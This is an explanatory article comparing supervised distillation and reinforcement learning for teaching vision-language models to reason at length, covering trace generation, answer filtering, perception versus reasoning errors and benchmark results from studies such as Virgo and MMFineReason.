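# Teaching vision-language models to reason at length: supervised distillation compared with reinforcement learning

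## What is slow thinking in a vision-language model?

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder. It takes images and text as input and writes text. Slow thinking means writing out a long chain of intermediate reasoning, often with checks and corrections, before giving the final answer. OpenAI's o1 made the practice famous in September 2024, mostly on mathematics and code, and researchers have since tried to teach it to vision-language models. They mainly use two methods. In supervised distillation, the model learns to reproduce reasoning that a stronger model wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and a program rewards the ones that end in the correct answer.

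Pictures add a difficulty that text problems mostly lack. A model can get a geometry question wrong because it reasoned badly or because it misread the diagram, and it is far from clear that longer reasoning helps it read the diagram correctly.

### From the image to the answer

Most open vision-language models have a similar design. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, which much of the research uses, as pairing a vision encoder with a language model. A small connector links the two.

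Suppose Qwen2.5-VL is given a 448 by 448 pixel image of a triangle ABC. Tick marks show that sides AB and AC are equal, the angle at A is labeled 40°, and the question asks for the angle at B. The encoder cuts the image into 1,024 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. The connector then merges every two-by-two block of patches into a single "visual token", a vector of the same length as those the language model uses for pieces of words. The resulting 256 visual tokens go into the language model's context alongside the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the language model treats them like the vectors for any other tokens.

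The language model writes its reply one token at a time, basing each token on the visual tokens, the question and its reply so far. A fast reply might be just "70°". A slow-thinking reply would contain the working before the answer: two sides are equal, so the angles at B and C are equal; 180 − 40 = 140, and half of that is 70; as a check, 40 + 70 + 70 = 180.

The encoder runs once, before the first word of the reply. All the later reasoning works from the same 256 vectors, so if the encoder failed to register a tick mark, further writing will not bring it back. (Many systems in 2026 also have tools for cropping and enlarging the picture, which gives them a second look.)

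The parts also differ in how they are trained. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the training of Qwen3-VL, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL. The first stage trains only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text recognition, while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. All three parts are then trained together on roughly two trillion tokens. The language model has therefore learned a great deal from text before it processes any images, which is one reason to suspect that much of the reasoning ability is in the language model.

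### Chain of thought, o1, QVQ and R1

Long reasoning began as a prompting technique. In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on complex tasks if the prompt contained worked examples, or merely the words "Let's think step by step", because the models then wrote out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. *A Survey of Slow Thinking-based Reasoning LLMs* (Pan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "slow thinking" to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is quick and intuitive, and System 2, which is deliberate and effortful. The analogy is loose, since the observable change is in the length and content of the text the model writes.

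OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, and accuracy rose with both more training and more thinking time per question. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. The gains on images were smaller. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 78.2% on MMMU, a test of university subjects, and from 63.8% to 73.9% on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures. Partly for competitive reasons, OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a summary, so outsiders could not copy the raw text.

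Researchers soon disagreed about how much slow thinking helped with images. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *VL-Rethinker* that slow-thinking models were only on a par with fast ones when problems included images, because Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an ordinary fast-answering model, slightly beat o1 on MathVista (74.8% to 73.9%) and MathVerse (57.2% to 57.0%). But in their own table, o1 scored much higher than Qwen2.5-VL-72B on MathVision, which consists of competition problems (60.3% to 38.1%).

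Alibaba's Qwen team released QVQ-72B-preview, with downloadable weights, on 24 December 2024. Willison (2024), in *Trying out QvQ*, described it as a vision-focused follow-up to QwQ, the team's text model from the month before. In the model card, *QVQ-72B-Preview*, Qwen compares it with its base model, Qwen2-VL-72B. QVQ gained about ten points on MathVision, nine on OlympiadBench and six on MMMU, but less than one on MathVista. Qwen also warns that during many-step reasoning the model may gradually lose focus on the image and hallucinate, and that it is not much better than its predecessor at recognising people, animals or plants. In 2025 Qwen described it as an exploratory model that "had many issues".

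The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The model reads only text, but its paper showed outsiders how to train a model to reason at length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for a correct final answer and for the right format. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its responses grew steadily longer, and at one point its use of the word "wait" during reflections suddenly increased. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a supervised stage on a few thousand examples. It also distilled R1's reasoning into several smaller models and released them. DeepSeek had thus already used both methods that image researchers would go on to compare, supervised distillation and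 reinforcement learning.

Commercial developers had not disclosed their techniques for slow thinking, and the first public attempts to reconstruct them concentrated on text problems. *Virgo* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one of the early attempts on images, gives some of the reasons. Images require perception as well as reasoning, and nobody knew how slow thinking would work when a problem involved both. Suitable questions were also hard to find. Du and colleagues gathered problems from eight visual datasets and filtered them for difficulty, but when they read the resulting traces, they found that many questions still depended more on perception than on reasoning.

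### Where the models stand in late 2026

Some tests from that period have since become too easy for the leading models. Vals AI has stopped running MMMU-Pro, a successor to MMMU, because scores have saturated (*MMMU Pro*, 2026). On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.6%, while o1 stood at 77.4%. The leading models score lower on newer tests. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a set of 161 questions about scientific images, Gemini 4 Carbon led in November, answering 64% correctly in all three of its runs. In Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), which covers office and engineering work with drawings, schematics and scans, Claude Fable 5.2 leads, meeting 57% of the harder grading criteria by weight.

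The leading laboratories disclose little about how they trained their models. The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment only in general terms. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100, found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year, with training data and training compute among the most opaque areas. Downloadable models only partly fill the gap. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the full data recipe. DeepSeek went further than most by putting R1 through peer review at *Nature*, which Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* called a rarity for an AI company. The Qwen team does disclose the order of Qwen3-VL's training steps after pre-training, which were supervised fine-tuning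 on long chains of thought, distillation from stronger teachers, and then reinforcement learning.

Controlled comparisons of the methods therefore have to come from researchers who work on open-weight models, which are usually much smaller than the leading models. A result from a model with seven billion parameters may not hold for the largest ones.

### Copying reasoning and rewarding answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions paired with target responses. It adjusts the model's weights to make each token in the target a little more probable, given the tokens before it. If a stronger model wrote the targets, this is called supervised distillation. The stronger model is the teacher, the model being trained is the student, and each chain of thought the teacher writes is a reasoning trace. In the triangle example, the student would receive the diagram, the question and the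 teacher's full derivation of the 70° answer, and would learn to reproduce that derivation. The student never has to find an answer itself during training, but someone has to supply the traces.

Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own attempts. The model answers the triangle question, say, eight times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A program compares each final answer with the stored one, and the update makes the successful rollouts more probable and the failed ones less probable. (GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, scores each rollout against the others for the same question.) Nobody needs to write derivations for this training, which only requires questions whose answers a program can check. But the model must already succeed some of the time, because if all eight answers are wrong, there is no successful rollout to reinforce.

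DeepSeek said it tried reinforcement learning alone because a model that imitates human reasoning is limited by the examples it imitates. A student model that imitates a teacher is arguably limited in the same way. But a small model with a much stronger teacher can improve a lot before it reaches that limit, and DeepSeek's distilled models outperformed the original instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

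Developers often combine the methods. A supervised stage that prepares a model for reinforcement learning is called a cold start. In on-policy distillation, a more recent hybrid, the student writes the response and the teacher gives feedback on every token. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it has just produced.

### Misreading the picture and misreasoning about it

Suppose a model answers 100° to the triangle question. It may have misread the tick marks as being on AB and BC. The angles at A and C would then both be 40° and the angle at B would be 100°, so the reasoning after the misreading is correct. This is a perception error, because the model extracted the wrong facts from the image. If the model instead reads the diagram correctly but subtracts 40° from 180° and answers 140°, without splitting the remainder between B and C, it makes a reasoning error. A reward that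 depends only on the final answer is the same for both errors.

A model can also misread an image despite a great deal of effort. One VIALS-AA task asks for the molecular weight of a numbered protein spot in a laboratory image. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed the image 20 times, with grids and reference lines, then gave a range of 50 to 70 kilodaltons. The correct range was 40 to 50. Artificial Analysis suggests that Grok measured from the printed label "22" instead of the faint spot the label points to. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly in six turns.

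A test's name also doesn't show which kind of error is more common. *Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retested questions that four models had failed. In one condition, a stronger model described the image and the original model did the reasoning. In the other, they swapped roles. On MathVista, nominally a test of mathematical reasoning, using the stronger model for description fixed more failures than using it for reasoning, for all four models.

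### Test questions and what a point means

A test question is in-distribution if it resembles the training data, as a new geometry diagram does for a model trained on other diagrams from the same collection. It is out-of-distribution if it differs in some stated way, such as showing a chart instead of a triangle, asking about physics instead of geometry, or requiring a free-form answer instead of multiple choice. A model may handle one of these changes and fail at another. Researchers normally apply both labels relative to the fine-tuning data alone. The trillions of tokens used in pre-training may well have included similar questions, and outsiders usually cannot check.

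Eight benchmarks recur in this research. The last column gives the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-72B, a fast-answering model from 2024, where available. The MathVerse score comes from Du and colleagues, and the others come from Qwen.

| Benchmark | Content | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista | Mathematical questions about many kinds of picture, including charts, diagrams and puzzles | 70.5% |
| MathVision | 3,040 problems from mathematics competitions | 25.9% |
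| MathVerse | 2,612 mathematics problems, in versions that shift information between text and diagram | 41.3% |
| We-Math | Visual mathematics problems, sorted by the concepts that each one requires | – |
| OlympiadBench | 8,476 olympiad-level problems in mathematics and physics, in English and Chinese | 11.2% |
| MMMU | 11,500 questions across 30 academic subjects | 64.5% |
| Geometry3K | Geometry problems with diagrams | – |
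| ChartQA | Questions about charts | – |

Geometry3K and ChartQA are also sources of training data. Du and colleagues trained models on about 500 problems from each, so the remaining problems in those collections are in-distribution for those models.

A point of accuracy is one percent of the questions on a test, or about 17 of the roughly 1,700 in MMMU-Pro. Vals AI puts the standard deviation of an MMMU-Pro score at about one point, so a one-point lead can easily be luck. Scores on smaller tests are noisier. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard deviation is about 1.4 points. The same gain in points can also be a larger relative improvement on one test than on another. QVQ scored nine points higher than its predecessor on OlympiadBench, which meant solving nearly twice as many problems, while its six-point gain on MMMU meant solving less than a tenth more.

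The testing procedure can change a model's score more than chance does. Qwen reported that QVQ scored 70.3% on MMMU and 20.4% on OlympiadBench. Qwen had not released its evaluation code, so Du and colleagues had to run the model themselves, and they got 66.0% and 27.9%. A four-point gap between two papers may come from the testing alone, and comparisons that test every model with the same code are more reliable.

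## How are long reasoning traces made and taught by supervised training?

Supervised distillation trains a student model to imitate reasoning traces. The loss is simple and has hardly changed, but good traces have been hard to get because for most of 2024 there was no vision-language model whose long reasoning researchers could copy. Researchers first made traces with templates and search, then described pictures in words to a text-only reasoning model, and later copied vision-language models that already reasoned at length.

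### The loss

For one training example, the student's loss is

L = −[ log p(y₁ | v, q) + log p(y₂ | v, q, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | v, q, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

Here v stands for the visual tokens, q for the question, and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the target response (the trace, then the answer). Each p is the probability the student currently assigns to the next target token, given the image, the question and all the earlier target tokens. Each token adds −log p to the loss, so a token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The sum is minus the logarithm of the probability of the full response, so it is called the "negative log-likelihood". Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), gives the same formula for a general prompt. With images, the prompt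 includes v.

The formula doesn't measure whether a statement is true or whether it came from the picture. In the triangle example, the student can predict "70" after "half of 140 is" from the text alone. It needs the image for only a few tokens, such as the ones that name the equal sides. Every token has the same weight, so a student can lower its loss on most of a long trace without getting better at reading diagrams. The final answer also has little effect on the loss, since it may be one token after thousands. Yu and colleagues describe many variants that weight tokens differently, including one that trains on the answer alone.

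Another limitation is that during training the student always continues from the teacher's earlier tokens, never its own, so it isn't trained to recover from the mistakes it would make. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

Researchers train the language model because it writes the trace, but they differ on whether to train the encoder and the connector too. *LLaVA-CoT* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) updated all the parameters of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. Freezing the encoder is a common way to save memory. *MMFineReason* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset of 1.8 million traces, lists the learning rate, batch size and image resolution but not which parts were trained. This omission matters because if the encoder and connector are both frozen, an image produces the same visual tokens before and after training, so any improvement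 must come from the language model making better use of them.

### Templates and tree search in 2024

For LLaVA-CoT, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o an image, a question and the correct answer. They asked it to respond in four tagged stages: a summary of the approach, a caption covering the relevant parts of the image, step-by-step reasoning, and a conclusion that had to match the given answer exactly. This produced about 99,000 examples, with questions from ten existing datasets on charts, documents, science, geometry and everyday scenes.

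Training on the staged traces raised the Llama model's average on six benchmarks from 56.6 to 62.4. Training on the same questions with their original short answers gave 59.0, so part of the gain did not come from the reasoning traces. Training on the traces with the tags removed but the text kept gave 60.9. On versions of the benchmarks restricted to reasoning questions, the model scored 63.1 with the stages in their natural order and 58.2 with them shuffled, barely above the original model's 56.9. A drop is expected, because reasoning that comes after the conclusion cannot affect it.

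Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Mulberry*, replaced the single teacher with a tree search by four models: GPT-4o, two sizes of Qwen2-VL, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Each model continues a partial solution to the end. All four then score every new step, and the algorithm deletes the low-scoring steps and everything after them. It updates the scores of the earlier steps and picks the next starting point with a formula that favors high-scoring and rarely tried steps. The search ends when it finds a correct path, or after 20 rounds. On 1,000 geometry questions, GPT-4o reached the right answer 58.2% of the time alone and 63.8% with tree search, while the four models together reached it 80.2% of the time.

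The search produced reasoning paths for 260,000 questions, averaging 7.5 steps each. Training on these paths raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 54.7 to 58.9 for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 39.7 to 50.7 for the weaker LLaVA-NeXT-8B. To teach self-correction, the researchers also inserted a rejected step into the correct path in 15,000 examples, followed by a sentence such as "The previous reasoning step is wrong and let's rethink it again." These examples raised a two-billion-parameter student's accuracy on MathVista from 50.9% to 51.7%, which could easily be chance.

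Dong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Insight-V*, had a model write one step at a time and choose after each step whether to continue or conclude. They sampled several traces per question, discarded those with wrong answers, and had Qwen2-VL score the rest from 1 to 100 for accuracy and detail. The best traces formed a training set of about 200,000 images. Yet a single model trained on these traces improved only from 59.2 to 60.6 on average over four benchmarks, and not at all on MMMU. The researchers got 62.1 by adding a second model, which read the trace and decided how far to rely on it. They argued that long traces often contain errors, and that a model which must answer directly from its own flawed trace does worse. (A successor, *Insight-V++* (2026), extends the work to video.)

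These systems are now mainly of historical interest. Their traces were orderly worked solutions, unlike the hesitant, self-correcting text of R1. The word "wait" appears 2,300 times in LLaVA-CoT's 100,000 examples and 1,122 times in Mulberry's 260,000. Vision-R1 reports 585,719 uses in its own 200,000 traces.

### Describing the picture to a text-only reasoner

DeepSeek-R1 gave researchers long traces they could read and copy, but it could not process images. Virgo worked around this by training on text problems without images. In *Vision-R1*, Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025) instead turned each image into words for R1, which they called "modality bridging". One of their examples is a bar chart of infant mortality in Kiribati from 2009 to 2019, where the answer is the rate for 2019. The VLAA-Thinking dataset also relies on written descriptions.

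1. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives the chart, the question and the correct answer. It writes a caption and some short reasoning.
2. The same model receives the chart and question again, together with its first attempt, and writes a description containing every detail needed for the answer. For Kiribati, this description gives the rate for each year, including 40.1 deaths per 1,000 live births in 2019.
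3. R1 receives only the description and the question. It reasons at length, rechecks the figures and answers 40.1.
4. The researchers discard traces with a wrong final answer, use rules to remove inconsistent ones, and replace some words so that the text reads coherently.
5. They pair the trace with the original chart and drop the description. The student then learns to write R1's reasoning directly from the picture.

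The questions came from the LLaVA-CoT and Mulberry datasets, and producing the 200,000 traces took 128 GPUs about two days.

Huang and colleagues show what can happen without the first step. The model's plain description of the Kiribati chart mentioned that each year's rate was printed above its bar but did not give the rates, so R1 could only guess. R1 wrote in its trace that the data were missing and that the real figure might be 34.2, but that it could not confirm this. A student trained on that trace would learn to write that the data are missing even though "40.1" is printed on the chart.

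The answer check would remove this trace because 34.2 is wrong, but it would not remove every trace with the same fault. Suppose a description of the earlier triangle mentions tick marks on two equal sides but doesn't identify the sides. R1 might assume that AB equals AC, because textbooks often draw isosceles triangles that way, and correctly answer 70°. The check would keep this trace, and the student would learn to assume something it should have read from the diagram.

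A description can also give away the answer. The model that described the Kiribati chart had been given the answer in step 1, and its detailed description includes the 2019 rate, 40.1. R1 then had nothing to work out, so in its trace it just checks that sentence repeatedly. Almost none of the trace covers the hard part for the student, which is finding the right bar and reading its label.

Whether the traces helped depended on the student model. The same Llama model that Xu and colleagues had used rose from 48.6% to 62.7% on MathVista, compared with 54.8% after training on LLaVA-CoT's data and 61.1% after training on Mulberry's. But the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 49.6 to 44.5 on average over three mathematics benchmarks. Huang and colleagues blame overthinking, since the trained model wrote very long responses and its correct reasoning was mostly in the shorter ones. They intended this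 model only as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Harder questions also tend to produce longer responses, so length may not be the whole explanation. A model that already answers well may also have less to gain from imitating imperfect traces.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

All of these pipelines filter traces by their final answer, a practice that comes from text models. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes an early example, STaR, a 2022 method that sampled reasoning traces from a model, kept the ones that led to the correct answer and trained the model on them. The check takes little compute because it only compares two short answers, but it doesn't show that the trace validly derives the answer.

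Guessing alone can let many bad traces through the filter. Suppose a teacher can solve 80% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It will guess right on a quarter of those, or 5% of the total, so about one in seventeen of the traces that pass will be lucky guesses. If the teacher can solve only 20% of the questions, it will guess right on another 20%, and half of the traces that pass will be lucky guesses. The filter is therefore least reliable on hard multiple-choice questions.

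A trace can even contradict its own correct answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) includes a question about where some yellow apples are in an image. The researchers began the model's reasoning with a false claim that the apples were at the top. The model's reasoning reached the same conclusion, but it then answered "bottom right", which was correct. An answer filter would keep this trace. Because the researchers planted the error, the example shows only that such traces are possible.

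Filtering traces by their final answer is even weaker when the teacher already has the answer. LLaVA-CoT gave GPT-4o the correct answer and instructed it to write traces that reached it, so checking the conclusion afterwards mostly tested whether GPT-4o had followed instructions. GPT-4o could have misread the image and still written plausible reasoning that ended in the required answer.

Some researchers check the reasoning as well. Insight-V uses a model to score it, though that model could misread the image too. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), which covers text problems, compares many traces for the same question and keeps the steps that recur, on the assumption that any particular error will be rare. This would not catch a visual mistake that the teacher makes every time. *VG-CoT* (2026) links each reasoning step to image coordinates, which show where to look for the objects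 it mentions.

Yu and colleagues collected mixed evidence on how much bad traces matter. In one study, selecting traces for relevant and coherent steps worked better than filtering by the answer alone. Others found that student models could benefit from traces with errors, perhaps because they learn the structure of reasoning more than its content, or learn to notice mistakes. Much of this work is on text. False claims about an image may do more harm, because the model tends to build on them. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) cites several studies in which multimodal traces frequently contained hallucinated steps, and others in which models accepted their own earlier hallucinations despite the image.

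### Copying a vision-language model that reasons at length

By late 2025, Qwen had released Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking, a large open-weight model that reads images and writes long traces, so the teacher could now work directly from the image. Lin and colleagues used this model to write all the traces in MMFineReason, published in January 2026.

They gathered about 2.4 million questions from existing open datasets, translated the non-English ones, and removed stray links and tasks that asked for drawings or code. If a question demanded a one-word reply, they reworded it to ask for reasoning. The teacher then received the image and question, with instructions to extract the relevant information, plan a solution, carry it out and check it. It did not see the answer, so the answer check here tested whether it could solve the problem itself.

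The researchers first removed traces that were too short, badly formatted or very repetitive. They then had a language model compare the teacher's final answer with the stored one, which removed about a fifth of the remaining traces. The published dataset has 1,770,926 examples and 5.1 billion tokens. Its traces average 2,910 tokens, compared with 1,063 in HoneyBee, an earlier dataset of 2.5 million examples. Mathematics makes up 79% of the examples, science 14%, puzzles and games 5%, and general questions 2%.

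The answer check also changed the mix of questions. It removed 4% of the traces for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, but 46% for Geometry3K and 61% for Raven, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Some of the discarded traces may have been right, since the stored answers they disagreed with could be wrong. The pipeline did not check the reasoning in the traces that passed.

Lin and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL-Instruct on this data, then applied a short stage of reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores over 14 benchmarks, with Qwen's own reasoning models of the same sizes for comparison.

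| Model size | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | Qwen3-VL-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 53.9 | 63.1 | 65.3 | 63.1 |
| 4 billion | 63.5 | 73.2 | 73.9 | 71.1 |
| 8 billion | 67.6 | 75.0 | 75.7 | 72.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the supervised stage, and the gains were largest in mathematics. At the 8-billion-parameter size, supervised training raised MathVerse from 62.1% to 82.2% and MathVision from 53.9% to 67.6%, but MMMU only from 69.6% to 71.3%. The final 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than Qwen's 30-billion-parameter reasoning model (74.5) but lower than its 32-billion-parameter one (77.9).

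Lin and colleagues also trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on two older datasets. It averaged 67.4 after training on MMR1, which has 1.6 million examples, and 65.1 after HoneyBee. They present these figures as evidence of MMFineReason's quality, but their tables also imply that neither older dataset improved on the untrained model's 67.6. MMR1 is the source of about 72% of the questions in MMFineReason, so a largely shared pool of questions raised the average by more than seven points with the new traces but not with the old ones. MMFineReason also has other sources and its own filters, which could explain some of the difference, but the comparison suggests that the traces matter more than the questions.

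The researchers next asked whether all 1.8 million examples were necessary. They had a smaller reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, try each question four times. Dropping the roughly two-thirds of questions that it got right every time left 586,000 examples. Keeping only those it failed all four times left 123,000, or 7% of the total. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on these hardest examples gave an average score of 73.3, compared with 75.0 for the full dataset after supervised training and 75.7 after reinforcement learning.

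Lin and colleagues credit the selection of difficult questions, but their other results suggest that a small dataset may do well without it. Training on MMR1's 1.5 million examples alone gave an average of 73.6 on reasoning benchmarks, compared with 72.8 for ViRL39K, a carefully cleaned set of about 36,000, and 71.0 for a set of just 814 mathematics examples. But Geometry3K's 9,000 examples gave only 66.4, perhaps because its diagrams and questions are so similar. A random sample of 123,000 examples would be the natural comparison for the hard subset.

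They also tested putting a written description of the image before each trace, much like LLaVA-CoT's caption stage. The description improved one logic benchmark by 1.1 points but brought no significant gain on MathVista or MathVision, probably because the long traces already contain the visual facts they use.

A model is unlikely to learn much mathematics from 814 examples. The student could probably already do most of the reasoning, and the examples taught it to write that reasoning out at length. Yu and colleagues cite similar results from text models, where fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough, and in one extreme case ten were. MMFineReason's students also had the advantage of belonging to the same Qwen3-VL family as their teacher. A student from another family, or one with weaker pre-training, might need many more examples to gain as much.

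## Can reasoning traces without images teach a model to reason about images?

If a few hundred traces are enough to make a model write out reasoning it could mostly do already, the traces may not need to include images. Du and colleagues tested this with Virgo in January 2025. Their text-only traces raised a 72-billion-parameter model's average score more than traces about images did. Later studies confirm that reasoning learned from text carries over to images. It is much less clear whether text is the better training material, because researchers have mostly compared hard text problems with easy visual ones.

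### Virgo

Du and colleagues expected training on text to work because the language model does most of the reasoning inside a vision-language model. They took about 5,000 traces written by two text-only reasoning models, an early preview of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. About 3,700 of the problems were mathematical and 900 scientific, and the rest were code and puzzles. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-72B on these traces with the image encoder frozen. The connector was trainable, but it processes only images, so training on text changed only the language model.

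For comparison, the researchers made two sets of visual traces, using questions about geometry, tables, charts and simple objects. QVQ generated the first set, of about 6,600 traces. The text-trained Virgo generated the second, of about 7,000, a method they call self-distillation. They kept only traces with correct answers and trained fresh copies of the original model on each set. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the same data.

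| Training data | MathVerse | MathVision | OlympiadBench | MMMU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2-VL-72B**, no extra training | 41.3 | 26.1 | 11.2 | 64.5 | 35.8 |
| Text | 48.4 | 38.8 | 29.9 | 64.6 | 45.4 |
| Visual, from QVQ | 37.6 | 37.7 | 25.0 | 62.6 | 40.7 |
| Visual, self-distilled | 47.4 | 35.0 | 27.2 | 65.8 | 43.9 |
| Text and self-distilled | 48.1 | 38.6 | 28.5 | 65.0 | 45.1 |
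| **Qwen2-VL-7B**, no extra training | 24.6 | 16.3 | 5.3 | 54.1 | 25.1 |
| Text | 32.2 | 24.3 | 9.8 | 47.1 | 28.4 |
| Visual, from QVQ | 29.2 | 20.5 | 9.0 | 48.3 | 26.8 |
| Visual, self-distilled | 37.5 | 23.1 | 10.3 | 50.7 | 30.4 |
| Text and self-distilled | 36.7 | 24.0 | 10.2 | 46.7 | 29.4 |

Training on the text traces raised the large model's MathVision score by almost 13 points and nearly tripled its OlympiadBench score, but its MMMU score hardly changed. The trained model averaged slightly higher than QVQ, which scored 43.4 on the same tests. Adding 7,000 visual traces to the text ones brought no further gain.

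The first thousand text traces produced most of the improvement on the two competition benchmarks, bringing the model to 39.5% on MathVision and 26.2% on OlympiadBench. That fits the idea that the traces mainly bring out an ability the model already has. MathVerse improved more gradually, from 42.5% with 1,000 traces to 48.4% with 5,000.

### Where the text traces fell short

The small model did better with the self-distilled visual traces, mostly because of its scores on MathVerse and MMMU. The 72-billion-parameter Virgo generated those traces, so the small model was learning from a much larger teacher. All four training sets lowered its MMMU score, and the text traces lowered it by seven points. Du and colleagues suspect that a small model handles long reasoning badly, especially on questions that don't need it.

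The large model shows a slight sign of the same problem. After training on text, its accuracy on MMMU's hard questions rose from 50.3% to 54.7%, but its accuracy on the easy ones fell from 74.6% to 72.9%. That is about eight more hard questions answered correctly and five fewer easy ones, out of 900 questions in all, so the pattern could be due to chance. The much larger gains on OlympiadBench and MathVision are better evidence that long reasoning helps most on difficult problems.

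Du and colleagues also trained the small model on text traces of different lengths, and those of medium length worked best. The model's average over the four benchmarks was 25.2 with traces of up to 2,000 tokens, 28.8 with 2,000 to 4,000, and 24.5 with 4,000 to 8,000, which is slightly below the untrained model's average. Mathematics dominated the longest group, so subject matter may be part of the reason. But the researchers point out that even on OlympiadBench their model's responses averaged under 4,000 tokens, so the longest traces may have taught it to write more than visual problems require.

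One of Virgo's failures involves a graph of unemployment by level of education. The task is to find the month in which the gap between two groups was smallest. The original Qwen model correctly answered "September" with no reasoning. Virgo misread the September figure and found a tie between August and September. Its reasoning trace noted that a tie was odd for a multiple-choice question, redid the subtraction, and raised the possibility of two answers. But it never rechecked the reading of the graph, and Virgo eventually chose August. Text problems give a model practice in checking its reasoning, but not in checking what it has read from an image.

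### Is slow thinking in the language model?

Du and colleagues conclude that slow thinking is "fundamentally associated with the language model component". Comparing Qwen2-VL-72B before and after text training supports much of this. The encoder was frozen and the training data contained no images, so changing only the language model was enough to produce long, and often better, reasoning about images.

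Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Reasoner*, tested whether training on text had just made the model better at answering without the image, which is possible because the wording of many benchmark questions gives away a lot. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 114,000 text traces from DeepSeek-R1 and then applied reinforcement learning on 57,000 text mathematics problems. To test the model, they hid the images in several benchmarks and removed every question that either the trained or the untrained model could consistently answer from the words alone. This removed about a third of MMMU and a quarter of MathVista. On the remaining questions, the trained model scored higher than the untrained one by 2.1 points on MMMU, 2.7 on MathVista and 3.2 on MathVision. These gains are smaller than Virgo's, but they are hard to explain by guessing from the text.

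A preliminary experiment by Liu and colleagues also suggests why long traces can damage a small model. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on long traces for text-only medical questions. About 17% of its responses to such questions never ended, often because the model kept rechecking itself. When the researchers capped the length of its thinking, accuracy on one medical test rose from 56.0% to 61.9%. Some of the small Virgo's losses on MMMU may have a similar cause, though Du and colleagues did not check for this.

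Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, transferred reasoning with no training at all. They took LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a vision-language model built on the text model Llama 3 8B, and Dart-Math, a version of the same Llama model that other researchers had tuned on mathematics. They then combined the weights of the two language models:

merged = base + 0.9 × (LLaVA − base) + 0.1 × (Dart-Math − base)

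The base weights cancel out, so each merged weight is 90% LLaVA's and 10% Dart-Math's. This only makes sense for models that share an architecture and a starting point. The merge leaves LLaVA's encoder and connector unchanged.

The merged model's accuracy rose from 25.4% to 28.9% on the mathematical part of MathVista and from 20.1% to 23.7% on MathVerse. Its answers to geometry and algebra questions also became much longer. The model gained 4.8 points on the MathVerse versions with most of the information in the text, but only 1.4 on those with the whole question inside the image. It lost three points on MathVista's general visual questions. The merge therefore improved reasoning much more than the use of images.

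This method isolates the language model's effect even more cleanly than Virgo's, but its results are less consistent. A 76-billion-parameter model gained about one point. A third model, Idefics2, got worse on MathVision with all five text models the researchers tried. Dart-Math is also an ordinary mathematics model, not one that reasons at length. When Chen and colleagues merged LLaVA with a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which does reason at length, the gains were smaller than with Dart-Math, at 1.6 points on the mathematical part of MathVista and 1.1 on MathVerse.

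Part of LLaVA's perception also seems to happen in its language model, where text training can change it. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced individual layers of that language model with the original Llama layers, and replacing early layers reduced performance on general visual questions the most. Image training may also affect how a model reasons about text. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied ten setups from six model families. They found a direction in the models' internal activations that distinguishes vision-language processing, and removed it while the models worked on text-only problems. This affected results on tasks including mental rotation and paper folding, and they conclude that the models use representations from their image training even when there is no image.

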